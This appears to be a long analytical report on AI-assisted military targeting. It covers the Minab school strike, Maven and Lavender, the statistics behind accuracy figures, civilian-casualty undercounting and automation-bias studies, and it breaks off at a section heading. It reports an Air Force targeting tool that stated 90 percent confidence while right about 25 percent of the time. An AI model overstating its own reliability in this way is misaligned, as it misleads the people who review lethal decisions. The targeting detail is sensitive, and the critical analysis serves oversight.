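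The same thing had happened in 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had misidentified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Several agencies reviewed and validated the target, but they were repeating the CIA's mistake to one another. Chinese diplomats had told the State Department about their new address a year earlier, but nobody had entered it in the military database. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff was "spread thin".

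The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command asked for vetting, the optional vote by the intelligence agencies. One former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a campaign.

Vetting might not have saved the school. The DIA, whose data carried the wrong label, sits on the vetting panel. Much would have depended on the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. According to the Times, intelligence officers are supposed to use its imagery or data to update and verify older DIA records. If its analysts had looked at current pictures of each building, they would probably have noticed the playground. But if they had only confirmed that the base was still there, vetting would have added four votes for a target that was still mislabeled.

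Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But he also described targeting as a career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm would have provided another check, but they did not assess the site before the strike, according to Bloomberg's account in EconoTimes, which linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Harici relays a report that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. A spokesman for the command denied that only one person had the job but gave no other number, according to TribLive. A former Pentagon official told the same outlet that the no-strike list was known to be out of date and that work on updating it had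 stopped. Public accounts don't establish whether the school was on the list.

The people who fired the missiles probably had even less information. The former intelligence officer supposes that the ship's crew received coordinates and had no idea what was there. If so, the approval of the strike list was one of the last points at which someone could have asked about the building.

### Warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

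In July, CNN reported that commanders had known something was wrong with the data. Three people familiar with the decisions said the target-development software had displayed alerts that intelligence on some Iranian targets was years old. According to Common Dreams, senior officials received messages that it "needed to be re-vetted". Both MIDB and MARS flagged the information as needing an update before use. A senior officer had to approve each target before it went on a strike list, which is the kind of human check officials describe when they defend these systems.

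Two of the sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. CNN's Cohen repeated both claims later that month in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The Pentagon referred questions about the July report to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation.

The commanders were also under pressure. According to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary by China's Xinhua news agency of CNN's report, Pentagon leaders pushed lower-ranking officers for targets in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts couldn't update everything, so they updated missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most directly threatened American forces before fixed sites such as the base in Minab.

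That order makes sense for updating records, because a launcher's position may be useless within hours and a building stays where it is. But a building's use can change, and the analysts had not checked recently whether this one's had. A fixed site is also the easiest kind of target to postpone. Central Command could have left the compound off the first day's list and struck it after someone had looked at a current picture. Boats and crews could have left the base in the meantime, but that would have been much less serious than delaying an attack on a launcher that was about to fire.

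Checking the targets against recent images need not have taken long. If 500 fixed targets carried the alert and an analyst needed ten minutes for each, the work would have taken about 83 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for seven people. The target count and the ten minutes are guesses, and a full vetting takes far longer. A quick check would have had a good chance of finding a playground, but it would have missed many other kinds of error, such as a clinic inside an ordinary office block.

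Commanders didn't know that the building was a school, because the analyst's note had never reached the target database. They could have known that the record was old, but they reportedly disregarded the warning. Linking the databases would deal with the missing note, but it would not make anyone act on a warning.

Judging the commanders' decision also requires details that nobody has published, such as how many targets carried the alert. If nearly every Iranian site had one, a commander would have known that the whole list was doubtful but not which targets to check first. It is also unclear whether the approving officers saw the alert beside each target or only as a general message about the list. An officer who approved the strike despite a specific warning about the Minab compound made a worse decision than one who accepted a general risk across hundreds of sites, although the general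 risk may have endangered more people.

The Joint Chiefs' 2016 standards already had a stronger rule: a target comes off the list when its information passes a cut-off date. CNN's sources said that some records, including the one for this compound, were more than ten years old. If the rule was still in force, either Central Command's cut-off allowed very old information or somebody set the rule aside. An alert that a busy officer can dismiss protects much less than a rule that removes the target automatically.

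### The dispute over AI's role

Investigators had looked at whether AI models or data-crunching programs caused the mistake, but officials told the Times in March that a common human error was more likely. Central Command publicly declined to discuss the strike or any role for AI.

A week later, Albergotti reported the same conclusion from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They blamed the people who build target lists from intelligence and satellite photographs. The compound had probably been on such a list for years, and AI at that time mostly helped the military identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI was unlikely to make this error, since software could have compared images or searched the internet. That may be true of software set up to run those checks, but Central Command already had Maven, and nobody has reported that it flagged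 the school.

Defense One (2026) took a different view in March, arguing that the strike indicated that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. The strike alone is weak evidence for that, because reviewers had also missed the school in the years before the war, when they were not trying to approve a thousand targets in a day. In April, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) compared Minab with two earlier mistakes in Afghanistan: the 2015 strike on a medical facility, which caused at least 42 deaths, and the 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American forces thus made terrible identification errors even before they had the current version of Maven.

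Bloomberg's September account of the unpublished inquiry gave the software a larger role. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials familiar with the findings described a chain of failures, from outdated intelligence and a wrong classification to compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes, military records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. EconoTimes also reports that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the system had cut the time needed to propose a target list from hours to minutes.

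On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired American general, told a conference in India that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. He was giving his own assessment and presented no findings from the inquiry. His remark is consistent with Bloomberg's report, which described Maven as informing a human decision. The disagreement is over how much the person checked before deciding.

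The March and September accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. The officials in March were mostly explaining where the mistake came from, and they were probably right. The building had stopped being part of the base by 2016, before Project Maven existed, so Maven cannot have caused the original error. Bloomberg's sources were describing how the error went uncorrected through the final weeks of planning. Trusting a recommendation too much is also a human error, so "human error" and "overreliance on AI" can both be correct.

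A recommendation from Maven may still have made the record seem more reliable than it was. If the software took the label from MIDB, its recommendation added no evidence that the building was military. In the odds formula given earlier for a reviewer's own evidence, it would have a $k$ of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. A hurried officer could easily have mistaken it for a second opinion. The former intelligence officer, who doubts that AI was to blame, thinks Maven may well have pulled recommendations from a database of targets that people had already validated. Bloomberg later described a similar process.

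It is harder to say whether the school would have survived without Maven. NPR reported that an earlier map of targets in Iran had included the building, so planners might have struck it anyway. But a command that drew up its list by hand might have chosen fewer targets for the first day and left out a naval compound in a small town. The inquiry could settle much of this if it has the target list from before Maven's recommendations and records of how long each officer spent reviewing the compound and what was on the screen.

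### What Central Command changed

The military finished the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, Cohen reported, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said Central Command had also restricted access to the inquiry's interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used them to avoid mistakes. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed investigators with no ties to the agencies involved in the strike. That is a fair reason to keep the DIA from judging its own data, but it doesn't explain why officers who were choosing targets couldn't learn what was said in the interviews.

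Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more open-source information about civilian activity, and planned targets go through a stricter refresh before commanders authorise a strike. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database, and officials say it does not select or remove targets on its own.

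These changes would probably have revealed the school, which was easy to identify because it had a playground visible from above, a fence separating it from the base and years of material online. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with a public service like Google Maps, and even that might have been enough. A civilian site with no sign and no website would be much harder to identify. Open sources can also mislead, since an enemy who knows that the software uses them could list a barracks as a school.

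It is less certain that a flag would have stopped the strike, because commanders had reportedly bypassed warnings already. A more specific flag could be more persuasive. An officer would find "This building appears to be a school" harder to dismiss than a notice that the file is old, and would find it harder to defend dismissing it afterwards. But if Maven flags hundreds of sites and the command still wants its list by morning, some officers will dismiss those flags too. The stricter refresh may therefore matter more than the software, if targets that fail it come off the list. Public accounts don't establish whether they do.

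The limit on correcting the database could also let the same mistake return. Suppose Maven flags a school and an analyst removes it from one day's list. Unless someone also changes the official entry, the building will still be listed as military for the next planner or system that uses MIDB. The flag would then be in much the same position as the analyst's note from 2019. Letting Maven rewrite the official record by itself would be risky, since a misread map could add false targets as well as remove them. It would be safer to send each flag to the DIA and block the target until a named analyst had answered it.

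Central Command could test the changes by running the altered software on its target list from February, with the Minab entry as it stood then, to see whether it flags the school and how many other sites it flags. Analysts could then examine current images of those other sites and count how many are civilian.

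## What an accuracy figure tells the person approving a strike

Such a count would give Central Command an accuracy figure, in this case the share of flagged sites that really were civilian. A percentage like this is probably the shortest useful description of software a reviewer can get, but it is easy to misread. "90 percent accurate" can describe a target list that is nine-tenths right or one that is mostly wrong. Even a correctly stated figure holds only for the settings and conditions in which it was measured.

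### What "90 percent" can mean

The base rate is the share of people in the searched population who are real targets. Sensitivity is the share of those real targets that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of everyone else that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who are real targets. A reviewer sees only flagged people, so precision is the relevant figure for the nomination under review.

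The numbers in this example are invented. A system searches the records of 500,000 men, 30,000 of whom are militants, and correctly classifies 90% of the militants and 90% of the other men.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militants | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Other men | 47,000 | 423,000 | 470,000 |
| Total | 74,000 | 426,000 | 500,000 |

Only 27,000 of the 74,000 flagged men are militants, a precision of about 36%. Other men outnumber militants almost sixteen to one, so the tenth of them that the system flags by mistake is a larger group than the nine-tenths of militants it flags correctly. The developer could still truthfully call the system 90% accurate, because it classifies 450,000 of the 500,000 men correctly, but software that flagged nobody would score 94% on that measure.

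With base rate $r$, sensitivity $s$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,r}{s\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

To reach 90% precision in this example without missing more militants, the system would have to cut the share of other men it flags from 10% to about 0.64%.

Lavender's list reportedly held 37,000 names at its peak. If 90% is the precision, a list that long contains about 3,700 mistakes. At 36% precision, it would contain about 23,500. The Israeli figure appears to be a precision, because intelligence staff reportedly obtained it by checking people the system had already marked, but an officer who heard only "90 percent" could not have known that.

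Published work sometimes blurs the difference too. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calculates that software said to recognise criminals by their faces could lead to between 4,800 and 9,600 wrongful convictions in London if it had 95% precision and 95% sensitivity. The paper's assumption that the two measures have similar values favours the software, because precision falls when the trait is rare, even if sensitivity stays the same.

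*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) shows the size of that fall with figures from COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, where the base rate of violent reoffending was 17.3%, the program's precision was 47%. The paper projects that its precision would fall to 8% at a base rate of 2%. An army should expect a similar fall if it tests software in a district with many fighters and then uses it in one with few, even if the software works equally well in both.

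### Samples and thresholds

Checking every name on a long list is expensive, so testers check a random sample. If a share $p$ of the $n$ people in the sample turn out to be correct, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a check of 300 sampled people finds that 90% were correctly identified, the margin of error is a little over 3 percentage points. The true precision is probably between 87% and 93%, so a list of 37,000 names probably contains between about 2,400 and 5,000 mistakes. Halving the margin would take four times as many checks. But the margin covers only chance differences between samples, and a larger sample won't correct for mistakes that the checkers share with the software.

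A sample of flagged people also gives no information about the targets the software missed, even if it shows fairly well how often the army's nominations are wrong. In the invented example, 3,000 of the 426,000 unflagged men are militants, so a random sample of 300 unflagged men would contain about two militants, too few to give more than a very rough estimate of how many the software missed.

The result no longer holds when somebody changes the threshold. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags anyone who matches enough suspicious attributes. Requiring more matches sharply reduces the number of innocent people flagged, but past a certain point the system also misses many real targets. The next table applies this to the 500,000 men, again with invented numbers.

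| Threshold | Militants flagged | Other men flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18,000 | 4,700 | 79% |
| Middle | 27,000 | 47,000 | 36% |
| Low | 29,100 | 117,500 | 20% |

Suppose testers measure 79% accuracy at the high threshold, and staff then switch to the middle one to get more targets. The change adds 9,000 militants and 42,300 other men, so fewer than one in five of the new names are militants. An officer who remembers the 79% when reviewing one of those names will trust it far too much. Even the new average of 36% is too high for these names, because it includes the stronger cases from the old list. Lavender's reviewers may have faced this problem whenever the threshold dropped.

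### What a check on sex can remove

The Lavender officer known as B. said he mainly confirmed that a target was a man. In the example above, this check would remove nobody, since the system searched only men. Suppose it also searches 500,000 women, none of whom are militants, and wrongly flags a tenth of them. The list grows by 50,000 women and its precision drops to 22%. Rejecting the women takes a few seconds each and removes just over half of the mistakes, but precision only rises back to 36%, because the 47,000 wrongly flagged men remain.

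Staff could also keep a rough running estimate of the error rate by counting the women they reject. If the armed group has no women, every woman on the list is a mistake, and if the software errs equally often on both sexes, about as many men are on the list by mistake. A jump in the count after a threshold change would warn staff of more mistakes. For Lavender the estimate would have been too low, because the handed-on phones that B. described put only men on the list by mistake. None of the officers mentioned such a count.

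The check itself can fail. The Intercept (2023) investigated a US drone strike in Somalia in which the strike team mistook a woman and a child for one adult man. B. had audio, whereas the American team was watching from the air.

Lavender's 90 percent accuracy figure covered only one of the judgements behind a strike. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the legal scholar Wolf divides these judgements into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and argues that armies must verify targets at every stage. If each judgement is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only about 73 percent of the time.

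### Confidence scores and the Air Force's 2021 test

The score beside a detection can be misread in a similar way, because a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right. A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that, for example, about 90% of the detections it scores at 0.9 are correct.

Calibration can break down because training only pushes a model's scores towards the labels on its training images. This does not necessarily make the model give lower scores to images unlike any of them. Many classifiers also produce scores that must add up to 1 across the classes they were trained to recognise. A detector trained to recognise only launchers and crane trucks has no "combine harvester" class, so it might give a harvester 0.9 for "launcher" merely because the harvester looks even less like a crane truck.

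In 2021 Daniel Simpson, then a major general and a senior intelligence officer on the Air Staff, told Defense One that an experimental US Air Force targeting tool had been right about 25% of the time but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". According to a later retelling in Military Times, the tool's accuracy dropped in real conditions. Simpson blamed the people who had fed the algorithm the wrong training data, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, and he was more worried by the misplaced confidence than by the low accuracy. He didn't think the Air Force should give up on using AI to detect targets.

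The earlier odds formula shows how far this error could mislead a reviewer. If the only other evidence were a vague old intercept ($k = 2$), a reviewer who trusted the tool's stated confidence would put the chance of a genuine target at 95%, when it was really 40%. With clear new footage ($k = 200$), the real chance would be above 98% despite the tool's overconfidence.

This was one experimental tool, and Simpson gave only round numbers, so the case doesn't show how well current systems are calibrated. Developers can correct overconfidence by adjusting scores to match test results, but the correction is reliable only in conditions like those of the test. It may fail when the weather or the enemy changes.

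### Maven's accuracy figures

The most quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from a Bloomberg report of February 2024. It said that in tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps, and that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in poor conditions. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the report's account of a summer evening in 2020, when a program at an Army base in North Carolina scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

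Snow, dense foliage and decoys are known to cause trouble for the algorithms, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) by Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties. Airwars also applies the figure of under 30% to desert such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, recounts that the algorithms also struggled in Ukraine with tanks that had lost their turrets. Such damage is a changed condition that testers might not think to include, though it is common in war.

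The oldest figures are worse. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in Somalia, where the Pentagon first fielded it at the end of 2017. Manson's book, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.

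These percentages seem to measure different things, so they don't form a single trend. "More than half of its detections were wrong" describes precision, the share of detections that are correct. "Identified objects 60% of the time" sounds closer to sensitivity, the share of real objects that the software finds. If so, the figure leaves out false detections. Precision is more useful than sensitivity to a reviewer who has been given a detection to assess.

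A model that scores lower than an analyst can still be useful for searching. If Maven misses 40% of objects and analysts miss 16%, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss about 6%. Kraus recounts that during an early live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But the extra detections come with false ones, and somebody has to sort them.

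These figures are out of date. Engineers have retrained the models many times, and computer vision has improved a great deal since 2024, so today's Maven probably does much better than 60% on a clear picture of a tank. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026*, a report from an American think tank, calls the technology mature and blames institutions for adopting it too slowly. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the image-recognition side of Maven, claims "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

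Officials have been more forthcoming with numbers about speed. In May 2025 the agency's director, Frank Whitworth, said that one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing and engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). SCSP may well be right about the technology, since the functions it calls proven are detecting changes in a scene and tracking objects such as vehicles and launchers. But a reviewer can't tell from "mature" or "high accuracy" whether the software works in today's haze, or whether a vehicle it has correctly found belongs to a farmer.

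### SKYNET and the shortage of known cases

A system that finds people is harder to test than one that finds tanks, partly because testers have so few confirmed examples. Classified slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA), dated June 2012 and published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe an attempt to find couriers in Pakistan from mobile phone records. The analysts started from "a handful of courier selectors" (selectors are identifiers such as phone numbers) and looked for other phones whose users behaved similarly. They then ran their classifiers on more than 55 million Pakistani selectors.

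NSA's *SKYNET* reports a cross-validation test, in which analysts held back known examples to see whether the classifier would find them. It missed half of the couriers and wrongly flagged 0.18% of everyone else. Better training data reduced that false alarm rate to 0.008%. Across 55 million selectors, the two rates would produce about 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms. If the data contained 1,000 real couriers (an invented number) and the classifier found 500 of them, about 10% of its flags would be correct at the lower rate and about 0.5% at the higher.

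Analysts can pursue only the people who score highest, and a list of the top 100 should be much more precise than a list of everyone above a threshold. According to the slides, selectors the agency was already monitoring appeared in the top 100 at 46 times the rate expected by chance. The NSA's analysts took this as a hopeful sign, but it partly measures agreement with the agency's earlier suspicions, which could be wrong. According to the archive entry for NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), the same slides label an Al Jazeera reporter as a member of a terrorist group, based on his travel to Peshawar and Lahore. A journalist who goes to meet militants may have travel patterns similar to a courier's.

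Critics focused on the number of known cases. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reports that the evaluation used seven known terrorists and 100,000 randomly chosen people. With seven cases, missing half means missing three or four people, and a different outcome in one case changes the result by 14 percentage points. If the classifier found four of the seven, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. The data scientist Patrick Ball told Ars Technica in February 2016 that a flaw in how the NSA trained the algorithm made the results scientifically unsound.

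No public evidence shows that anyone used a SKYNET score to choose the target of a strike, although Ars Technica suggested that the program may have mislabelled thousands of innocent people, possibly leading to their deaths. An agency that finds a courier may prefer to follow him rather than kill him. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt* notes that Martin Robbins of The Guardian disputed both The Intercept's and Ars Technica's accounts. The statistical criticism holds whatever the NSA did with the output, because seven people are too few to support a precise error rate.

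### Why armies seldom learn their error rate in the field

In principle, an army could get the missing test results during a war by checking after each strike whether it had hit what it meant to hit. It can often do this for vehicles and buildings from imagery. For people, someone has to establish who the dead were, often in territory the army doesn't control.

When nobody checks who was killed, officials may assume that the dead were militants. US Africa Command once reported that 110 air strikes in Somalia had killed 800 "terrorists". Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International USA told The Intercept (2019) that it was "just not plausible" that none of them were civilians. Taken literally, the count would mean that the command's targeting was perfect. Experts also warned in The Intercept (2020) that looser American targeting standards could lead officials to count more dead civilians as combatants.

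Assuming that everyone killed was a militant unless shown to be a civilian can badly distort a measured error rate. Suppose that strikes kill 100 people, 30 of them civilians, but investigators can show that only five were civilians. If they count the other 95 as militants, they will report 95% precision when the true figure is 70%. If developers later used those records as labels, they would also train the next model on 25 civilians labeled as militants.

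Outside counts of civilian deaths can be many times higher than official ones. *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived 2025 Airwars page, estimates that American actions since 2007 had killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces had confirmed five. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, which may contain errors, but the official figure also depends on which deaths the military accepts as proven. US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025, although it has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia so far in 2026, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026).

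When a mistake comes to light, it is often because outsiders kept asking. After a strike in Syria aimed at an al-Qaeda leader, the Pentagon claimed to have killed a senior operative. The Washington Post called that claim into question, 3 News Now reported. Central Command eventually acknowledged that the dead man was a farmer, but it released that finding months after completing its investigation, according to ABC News' *US airstrike targeting al-Qaida leader in Syria killed a farmer*. A tally based on the military's first announcements would have counted the strike as a success.

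Even a confirmed civilian death may not help anyone measure the software's accuracy. In February 2024 a US strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. American forces hit more than 85 targets that night, and Schuyler Moore of Central Command said that month that computer vision had helped identify them. The military accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the software, a spokesperson first said that nothing indicated any use of AI, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

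Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they don't examine the technology used to choose the target. Al-Rawi's death would not necessarily count as an identification error either. If the car was a valid target and the software found it, the detection was correct, and the failure was in the estimate of who was nearby.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

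*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, tries to get around the missing records by comparing a whole campaign before and after the software arrived. Manson reports that Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase used by US special forces, so Shabibi compares Airwars' records for the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny summarises the results.

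| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also more than doubled. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about two-thirds of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes, and the rest reflects a rise to 0.52 deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 14% to a little over 20%, but with only 64 strikes in the first period, chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

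Shabibi acknowledges that other things changed at about the same time. President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which ended a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began using private contractors more. The Intercept dates the new designation to March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some months under the looser rules. Comparing only those months with the period after December would better separate Maven's arrival from the change in rules, but it would leave very few strikes to compare.

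The date Maven arrived is also a poor guide to when anyone started using it. Kraus recounts that the special operators in Somalia found the software useless at first and disconnected it. They later found it somewhat useful with a contractor's help, but he doesn't say when. The software may therefore have played no part in any strike for an unknown part of the "after" period.

The strike counts are also uncertain. Several forces carry out air strikes in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that observers may attribute another country's strike to the United States, or a US strike to another country. New America still considers Airwars' data an important source, but anyone using them should allow for that uncertainty.

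Shabibi argues that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somalia figures fit his argument, but they can't show that Maven failed to help, because looser rules could have hidden an improvement in individual strikes. He doesn't claim to have shown that Maven caused the deaths. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and he calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

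Maven could also have contributed to the deaths by helping a command with looser rules find and approve more targets. An accuracy figure wouldn't show this effect, because each strike could have been as accurate as before.

### The strike at Barisha

A correct detection can lead to disputed deaths, as happened during a raid in Syria. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was aimed at the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

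One of the men in the vehicle, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends had finished a day's work at an olive press and were driving home. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm.

A tester scoring the software would have marked the detection as correct, because the vehicle was there. The people in command had to judge separately whether the vehicle's passengers threatened the raid, and they could have made the same decision if an observer had spotted it. But if Maven had not detected the vehicle, perhaps nobody would have attacked it. Better sensitivity gives reviewers more objects to judge, and it protects civilians only if the reviewers judge them well.

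Maven's supporters argue the opposite from the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians and was carried out without Maven. A member of the project's team wrote that the victims would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed AI for drone cameras. Kraus thinks software could plausibly save lives by spotting civilians whom people miss, but considers automation's net effect on civilian deaths unclear. Barisha and Kabul are single cases, and the argument about each depends on what a commander would have done with different information.

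The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated the strike, and never released the results.

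## Whether better information leads to better decisions

Accuracy figures and confidence scores protect civilians only if the reviewers who see them make better decisions. Reviewers are prone both to trusting a system's output too much (automation bias) and to rejecting output that deserves trust (algorithm aversion). Information that corrects one error can worsen the other. A reviewer who hears that a detector often errs may ignore it when it is right. Experiments show that what people learn about a system changes how much they rely on it, but there is much less evidence that it helps soldiers tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

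### West Point cadets and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Both groups were about 22 years old on average and had attended university. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy, using a guide to three features of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds per picture and some features hidden. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst gave advice after the participant's first answer, and the participant could keep that answer or switch.

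Participants were told very little about the adviser beyond whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was still being tested and trained. The descriptions included no accuracy figure. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time under either description.

Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. They switched at almost the same rate whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human. The public switched in about 12% of rounds however the adviser was described. The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, presumably because the rounds were counted differently. By either measure, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

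To measure automation bias, the researchers looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

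Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets' trust in AI is better calibrated than the public's. That may be true, but a simpler possible explanation is that the public had more reason to take advice because they were worse at the task. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%, barely better than chance. The difference in trust remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

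Whether switching is sensible depends on how good both parties are. If a participant is right with probability $h$, the adviser is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent, then when they disagree the adviser is right with probability

$$\frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + h(1-a)}$$

If a cadet who is right 77% of the time disagrees with an adviser who has 90% accuracy, the adviser would be right 73% of the time, so the cadet should switch. An adviser with 50% accuracy would be right in only 23% of disagreements, so the cadet should keep the original answer. The cadet can't tell from the phrase "extensive testing" which of these advisers is giving the advice. Cadets who gave the phrase weight were behaving sensibly, but it couldn't have improved their answers, because it was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment. The result therefore shows that future officers respond to a statement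 about testing, but not that a true statement would lead them to better decisions.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, and treats this as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably much too high, because the 516 rounds counted for the cadets are close to the number expected if the researchers included every easier round with AI advice. In many of those rounds, the cadet must already have had the right answer and so had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the algorithm.

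The study can't establish why the cadets did better. West Point teaches them about AI but also selects them, and the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets did. The researchers argue that the three-year gap matters little, and they accept that they cannot prove the training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers from a course of 529, rewarded with 0.1% of the course's points. The design also couldn't test what happens when software fails to flag something it should have.

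### Experience with AI and automation bias

The public sample came from an earlier survey of about 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used that survey to test whether a little knowledge of AI is worse than none. Its index combined participants' familiarity with AI, their experience of using it and their answers to two quiz questions. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top.

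Horowitz and Kahn read this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge overestimate how much they know. The curve fits that idea, but it shows only how often people switched. Because half of the advice was correct, people who switched more often did not necessarily make more mistakes. There were also few people at the high end of the knowledge index. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran up to 0.86, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

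The West Point study tested this more directly by looking at who followed wrong advice. A participant's score on the AI index made no detectable difference once the model controlled for the other factors. General knowledge of AI may still help, but neither study gives an army much reason to expect an introductory course to protect reviewers from a particular detector's mistakes.

The earlier survey also suggests that a vague assurance may have only a small effect. Among people who received AI advice, the "extensive testing" description raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points. Making the pictures harder raised it by about twice as much.

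### Experiments with Israeli soldiers and Australian cadets

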